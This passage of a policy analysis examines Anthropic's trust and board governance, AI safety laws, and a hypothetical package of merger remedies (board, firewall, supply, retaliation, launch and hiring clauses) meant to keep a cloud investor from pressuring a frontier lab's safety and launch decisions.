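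The founders' share controls the three of seven board seats that the trust does not fill. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board. The trust's share has no expiry date.

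The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October, and the trustees choose new members themselves. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

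The trust does not decide whether to release a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general give its safety committee a clearer power to stop a release.

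Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell was Microsoft's finance chief until 2009, long before Microsoft invested in Anthropic. The connection is probably harmless, but a remedy that barred directors with ties to an investor would need a cut-off date for past ties.

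An earlier version of the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, early October 2026). If an investor wanted a copy of an unreleased model, the trust could learn of it in time for its directors to object.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty legally protects directors who choose an expensive delay, but it seldom requires one. Under Delaware law, a shareholder in a listed company never needs more than $2 million of stock to sue over the balance. Amazon and Google could therefore sue the directors for neglecting their financial interests, but a member of the public harmed by a model could not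 bring such a suit.

The supply and funding contracts are outside this structure. Rijo found that the revenue targets attached to Google's money and the measure of chip capacity attached to Amazon's were blacked out in the published versions. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

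### Whether the people it restrains can change it

Critics of Anthropic's structure object that the founders helped design it, helped choose the first trustees, and still have most of the power to change it. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

One way the founders and employees can resist the trust is by contesting one "designated" seat among the four it fills. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The seat matters because without it, the trust has three directors and the founders' share elects the other three.

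Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects a committee of independent directors, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Management can therefore help send a dispute with the trust to a vote of its own employees. Employees might well side with the trust in a dispute about safety, but they also own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

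A vacancy can also weaken the trust. In early October, one of its four board seats was empty, leaving the board evenly split between three of its directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as loops noted. The trust could fix this by filling the seat, but a trust that is slow to appoint directors can lose its majority without any amendment to the rules.

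Defenders can reply that no single group can rewrite the arrangement. Stokel-Walker describes changing it as very difficult because several parties have to agree. Under the early October charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Anthropic also has a fair reason not to make the rules permanent, since a bad trustee or a badly drafted power would then be permanent too. The filing says its provisions for ending the special shares are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

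The reply is stronger for investor pressure than for the founders' own mistakes. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Some observers worried that Amazon and Google would join that supermajority. This is now much less likely because their shares are non-voting, although Delaware law lets even a non-voting class vote on charter amendments that harm its particular rights.

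An investor could still ask the founders for an amendment in return for chips when the lab badly needs them. A merger remedy could prevent this by requiring the authority's consent to any change, as Fox's ring fence for Sky News would have done. Protecting a structure the lab had already chosen is easier to justify than imposing a new one. However, the authority would still need jurisdiction over the investment.

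### AI safety laws

AI safety laws avoid the problem of jurisdiction because they apply to a lab regardless of who owns it. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If revenue stayed at that rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

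California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who work on those risks if they report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties in January 2027.

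These laws can help a careful lab by making its rivals do some of the same safety work, so that it loses fewer customers by being cautious. No merger remedy could do that, because a remedy binds only the companies in one deal. The laws also make it easy for the lab to refuse an investor who wants it to skip a required test.

These legal routes protect a lab much less once it has done everything the law requires. Suppose a lab has run every required test but wants three more months because its engineers do not understand one of the results. An investor that supplies its chips can lawfully tell it to launch, and can send the next chips to another customer if it refuses. SB 53 might not protect an employee who reported this, because pressure to release a model that meets the legal standard may be neither a violation nor a sign of catastrophic danger.

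The EU's code of practice, which most leading labs have signed, addresses the problem more directly. Under the code, a healthy risk culture includes sufficient independence for the staff who assess serious risks. But the code applies to the lab, so it gives those staff some protection from their own managers and imposes no duty on a cloud provider as an investor.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, even where the framework is stricter than the law otherwise requires. A cautious lab could use this against an investor pushing for an early launch by promising in its framework to hold back any model with an unexplained test result. Launching such a model would then be illegal. However, a $1 million penalty would be too small to deter a large investor, and the lab would pay it. The investor could also press the lab to weaken the framework first, but the lab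 would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

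## A worked remedy package for a hypothetical investment

In this hypothetical deal, a cloud company pays $10 billion for a 20% non-voting stake in a frontier lab, valuing the lab at $50 billion. The investor gets an observer seat on the lab's board, a right to consult its managers on important decisions, and a launch-parity clause. It also supplies 60% of the lab's computing power and sells a competing model. The lab's UK sales exceed £100 million a year, and the companies seek clearance before completing the deal.

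### Who could review it, and for what harm

The UK could probably review the deal. The investor would need at least material influence over the lab, and the deal would have to meet one of the three size tests described in Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. The lab's UK sales are high enough to meet the turnover test. Material influence is less certain, because the investor has no votes and its stake is below the usual 25% threshold. But Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) warns that investors can seldom be sure a minority stake is outside the CMA's jurisdiction.

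The computing contract would be the CMA's best evidence of influence. In the Amazon case, the CMA redacted the share of computing that Anthropic bought from Amazon, so the public cannot compare it with the 60% here. A better measure of dependence than this share is how long the lab could keep serving its customers if the investor stopped supplying computing.

The UK's proposed reforms might not change the result. Conventus Law's *UK government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* lists the only factors the CMA could consider under the reforms: shareholdings and votes, board representation, vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. This investor has no veto, and an observer might not count as board representation. But the observer would receive confidential papers, and the computing contract is a commercial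 arrangement.

The European Commission almost certainly could not review the deal, because the investor cannot block the lab's strategy and the lab gets 40% of its computing elsewhere. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extended scrutiny to minority stakes that give no control, but guidelines only explain how the Commission assesses a merger and cannot widen the legal definition of one. Germany might be able to act under its lower threshold. A US agency could challenge the stake under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, but would have to persuade a judge that the stake was likely to harm competition.

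The most promising theory of harm is that the investor could use the lab's secrets, or its control of the lab's chips, to delay or weaken a lab model that competes with the investor's own. This theory would justify keeping the investor out of the lab's launch decisions, whether it wanted to speed up a launch or delay it.

A&O Shearman's *A more flexible approach* notes that the CMA no longer presumes against behavioural remedies in the first phase of a review, but still requires them to be clear-cut. Deleting the observer seat and the launch-parity clause might qualify, since each is a single change to a contract. Rules on information and chip supply would probably need an in-depth investigation. The investor should not receive any of its new rights in the meantime. The timetable in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) shows that the authority took 16 weeks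 from inviting comments to deciding that it could not review Google's deal.

### How much notice the lab needs

The lab uses 100 units of computing, 60 from the investor and 40 from other suppliers. It needs 50 to serve its customers and uses the other 50 for research, which includes safety tests. It can add 3 units a month from other suppliers. If the investor gives *m* months' notice before it stops supplying the lab, the lab will have 40 + 3*m* units when the notice period ends.

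| Notice | Units left | Left for research | Left for research if the lab can add only 2 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49 | None, and 1 too few for customers | None, and 4 too few for customers |
| 4 months | 52 | 2 | None, and 2 too few for customers |
| 12 months | 76 | 26 | 14 |
| 20 months | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Four months' notice would let the lab keep serving its customers but would nearly end its research and testing. Twelve months would leave research with about half its former computing, and replacing all of the computing would take 20 months. The lab would survive with twelve months' notice, but losing half its research computing would still be a severe punishment for delaying a model, and managers who expected it might give in.

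These results depend heavily on how fast the lab can find new capacity. FTC staff cite reports from late 2023 of developers waiting several months to rent AI chips on the major clouds. The results also depend on customer demand. If the lab's customers needed one more unit every month, they would need 62 after a year, leaving only 14 for research even if the lab added 3 units a month.

An authority could require 20 months' notice, but the investor would then have to keep all 60 units available for the last eight months, although the lab would need fewer of them each month. A staged withdrawal would tie up less of the investor's capacity. After 12 months the lab has 76 units from other suppliers, so it needs only 24 from the investor to stay at 100. The investor could take back 36 units then and another 3 each month until month 20. Counting one unit supplied for one month as a unit-month, the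 investor would supply 108 unit-months over those eight months instead of 480.

The lab would also bear a cost, because it would pay for new capacity before it lost the old. By month 12 this overlap would total 198 unit-months, or about two months of the lab's normal use. The lab could use the extra computing for research, but it might pay more for the new capacity than for the old. FTC staff found that some providers gave their lab partners discounts significantly larger than certain advertised discounts.

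The trustee should repeat the calculation every year. If the lab doubled in size and still got 60% of its computing from the investor, it would have 120 units to replace. At 3 a month, that would take 40 months.

### The draft clauses

| Clause | Text | Part of the deal it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The investor shall not appoint a director or observer, acquire any new governance right, or hold more than 20% of the lab, counting convertible notes. | Observer seat and stake |
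| Advice | The investor may comment on a safety decision only in writing, to the lab's safety committee, with a copy to the trustee. | Consultation right |
| Firewall | Only named operations and security staff at the investor may receive the lab's launch dates, test results or computing forecasts, and only to run the service or prevent harm. | Information the investor gets as supplier |
| Supply | The investor shall deliver the scheduled capacity on the agreed terms and let the lab buy elsewhere without penalty. After 12 months' notice it may withdraw 36 units, then 3 a month. | Computing contract |
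| Retaliation | The investor shall not treat the lab worse because of a safety decision. For 12 months after one, it must prove that any worse treatment had another cause. | Computing contract and future funding |
| Launch | The lab may launch elsewhere first, and may restrict or withdraw a model on the investor's cloud without penalty. The investor may suspend a use that is causing serious harm if it reports this within 24 hours. | Launch-parity clause |
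| Safety committee | Experts whom neither the investor nor the lab's chief executive can choose or remove must approve large training runs, dangerous tests and releases. | Pressure passed on by the lab's managers |
| Hiring | For 90 days after the lab dismisses or replaces its chief executive, the investor shall not offer jobs to its staff as a group. | Threat to absorb the lab's team |

A monitoring trustee with access to both companies' files would oversee all eight clauses.

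The board clause covers "any new governance right" because an investor can learn a lab's plans without a seat or a vote. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Amazon and Anthropic mentions a right of first notification, under which Amazon would learn early of any possible change of control at Anthropic and could make a counteroffer. The hypothetical investor has no such right but could ask for one later.

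The safety committee is the hardest clause to justify, because the harm comes from the investor and an authority cannot use a merger remedy just to improve the lab's judgment. The authority could argue that the retaliation clause depends on the committee, because the lab could claim protection for any delay unless someone other than its sales managers certified which delays were about safety. That argument supports a committee that records and certifies decisions. It less clearly supports one that can stop a release, so the lab might have to offer that power voluntarily.

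Competition for scarce staff could justify the hiring clause. FTC staff left open whether partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs might concentrate AI talent in a few companies. They pointed to three 2024 deals after which the heads of the start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept joined Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively.

The investor might pay less than $10 billion for a stake with these conditions, or abandon the deal. The lab would then have to raise the money elsewhere, perhaps from an investor that faces no such conditions.

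### The investor asks for an earlier launch

Suppose the investor's head of cloud sales phones the lab's chief executive in March and asks to move a launch from August to May. The firewall makes this call less likely, because the head of sales should not know about the August date. If the investor still wants to make the request, the advice clause requires it to write to the safety committee. It can argue there, perhaps correctly, that three more months of testing would find nothing.

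The advice clause fails if the two executives settle the matter by phone and neither reports it. The trustee would see a 20-minute call with no matching letter, and perhaps a launch plan that changed the same week. That would justify interviewing both executives but would not prove what they discussed.

The same clauses would apply if the investor asked for a delay so that its own model could catch up.

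### The investor hints at slower chip deliveries

The day after the lab postpones a model, a manager at the investor mentions that the next data centre may be late. Because of the supply clause, this is a weak threat to the 60 units already scheduled. If those units do arrive late, the retaliation clause requires the investor to prove that the delay was unrelated to the postponement.

The hint may still work if the lab wants more than the schedule guarantees, such as another 20 units next year for a larger model. The investor has not promised these, so it can refuse to sell them without missing a delivery date. The retaliation clause covers such a refusal in principle, but the investor could truthfully reply that several other customers wanted the same chips.

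The trustee would see every scheduled delivery arrive on time while talks about the extra 20 units stalled. Internal records might show who got the chips instead and when the investor made that decision. A dispute could take months to resolve, and the lab would have to plan its next model without the chips. The supply clause therefore protects the lab's current work much better than its growth.

### The investor offers jobs during a leadership crisis

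The lab's board dismisses the chief executive on a Friday, and by Sunday the investor wants to offer jobs to the entire staff, much as Microsoft did in 2023. The hiring clause gives the board 90 days to explain its decision and find a successor. The supply clause also helps because employees who stay know the lab will keep its chips.

Neither clause binds other companies that might want to hire the staff. Employees could also apply to the investor one at a time, and the lab cannot force them to stay if they no longer trust its board. The trustee could easily detect a public offer to the whole staff, and a court could order the investor to withdraw it within days. A wave of individual applications would be much harder to interpret, since people at a lab in crisis have good reasons to look for other jobs.

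The hiring clause also has a disadvantage for employees. If the board has made a bad decision, the chance to leave together may be their best way to reverse it. A short ban on group offers that still allows individual applications limits this disadvantage but makes the clause easier to evade.

### The lab's own chief executive wants to rush

The chief executive wants to beat a rival to market and cuts testing from eight weeks to three. The investor has not asked for this, so the clauses that restrict the investor don't prevent it. Only the safety committee could stop the launch, and only if the order gave it that power.

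If the committee doesn't have direct access to the test results, it might approve the launch because the chief executive left the worst ones out of its papers. The chief executive might also claim that the investor will hold back chips if the launch slips. The advice clause helps the committee test that claim, because the committee can check whether the investor has written to it and ask the trustee about other contacts.

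The trustee would see a shorter test plan but no sign of pressure from the investor. If the committee had seen all the results and still approved the launch, the trustee would have no breach to report, even if the decision was reckless.

### The investor sees a danger the lab has missed

The investor's security staff notice that customers are using the lab's newest model to break into hospital computers. The firewall lets the staff report the misuse to the lab, and the advice clause lets them contact the safety committee directly. Under the launch clause, the investor can immediately suspend those customers' use of the model. The trustee would see a dated warning, a suspension report and the lab's response.

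The package works much less well before a model is released. The firewall's most serious drawback is that it keeps the investor's AI researchers from seeing the lab's test results, so they cannot spot a mistake in them. The committee could invite these researchers to review a model in confidence, but a lab that has overlooked a danger may not realise that it needs their help.

An investor with a competing model might also exaggerate a danger to keep the lab's model off the market. The committee would have to judge the evidence, and the trustee could check whether the investor had restricted its own model for similar problems.

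Regular safety talks could also create a legal risk, because the two companies compete and US enforcers were still undecided about such talks in September 2026, according to Law360. Permission in a UK order would not protect the companies from a US lawsuit.

### Evasions and costs

| Clause | Channel closed | Likely evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Early warning from board papers | Private calls to directors | The lab loses an experienced adviser |
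| Advice | Unrecorded pressure on managers | Raising launches in meetings about chips | Slower everyday communication |
| Firewall | Use of the lab's secrets | Guessing launch dates from idle chips | The investor's researchers catch fewer mistakes |
| Supply | Sudden loss of computing | Refusing to supply growth | The investor must reserve chips for up to 20 months after giving notice |
| Retaliation | Punishment through funding, prices or service | Finding a plausible commercial reason | The lab may label ordinary delays as safety decisions |
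| Launch | Forced simultaneous release | Lower fees for launching everywhere at once | The investor's customers may get models later |
| Safety committee | Pressure passed on by managers | Giving the committee incomplete results | Good models may come out late |
| Hiring | Group job offers in a crisis | Recruiting employees one at a time | Staff lose leverage over a bad board |
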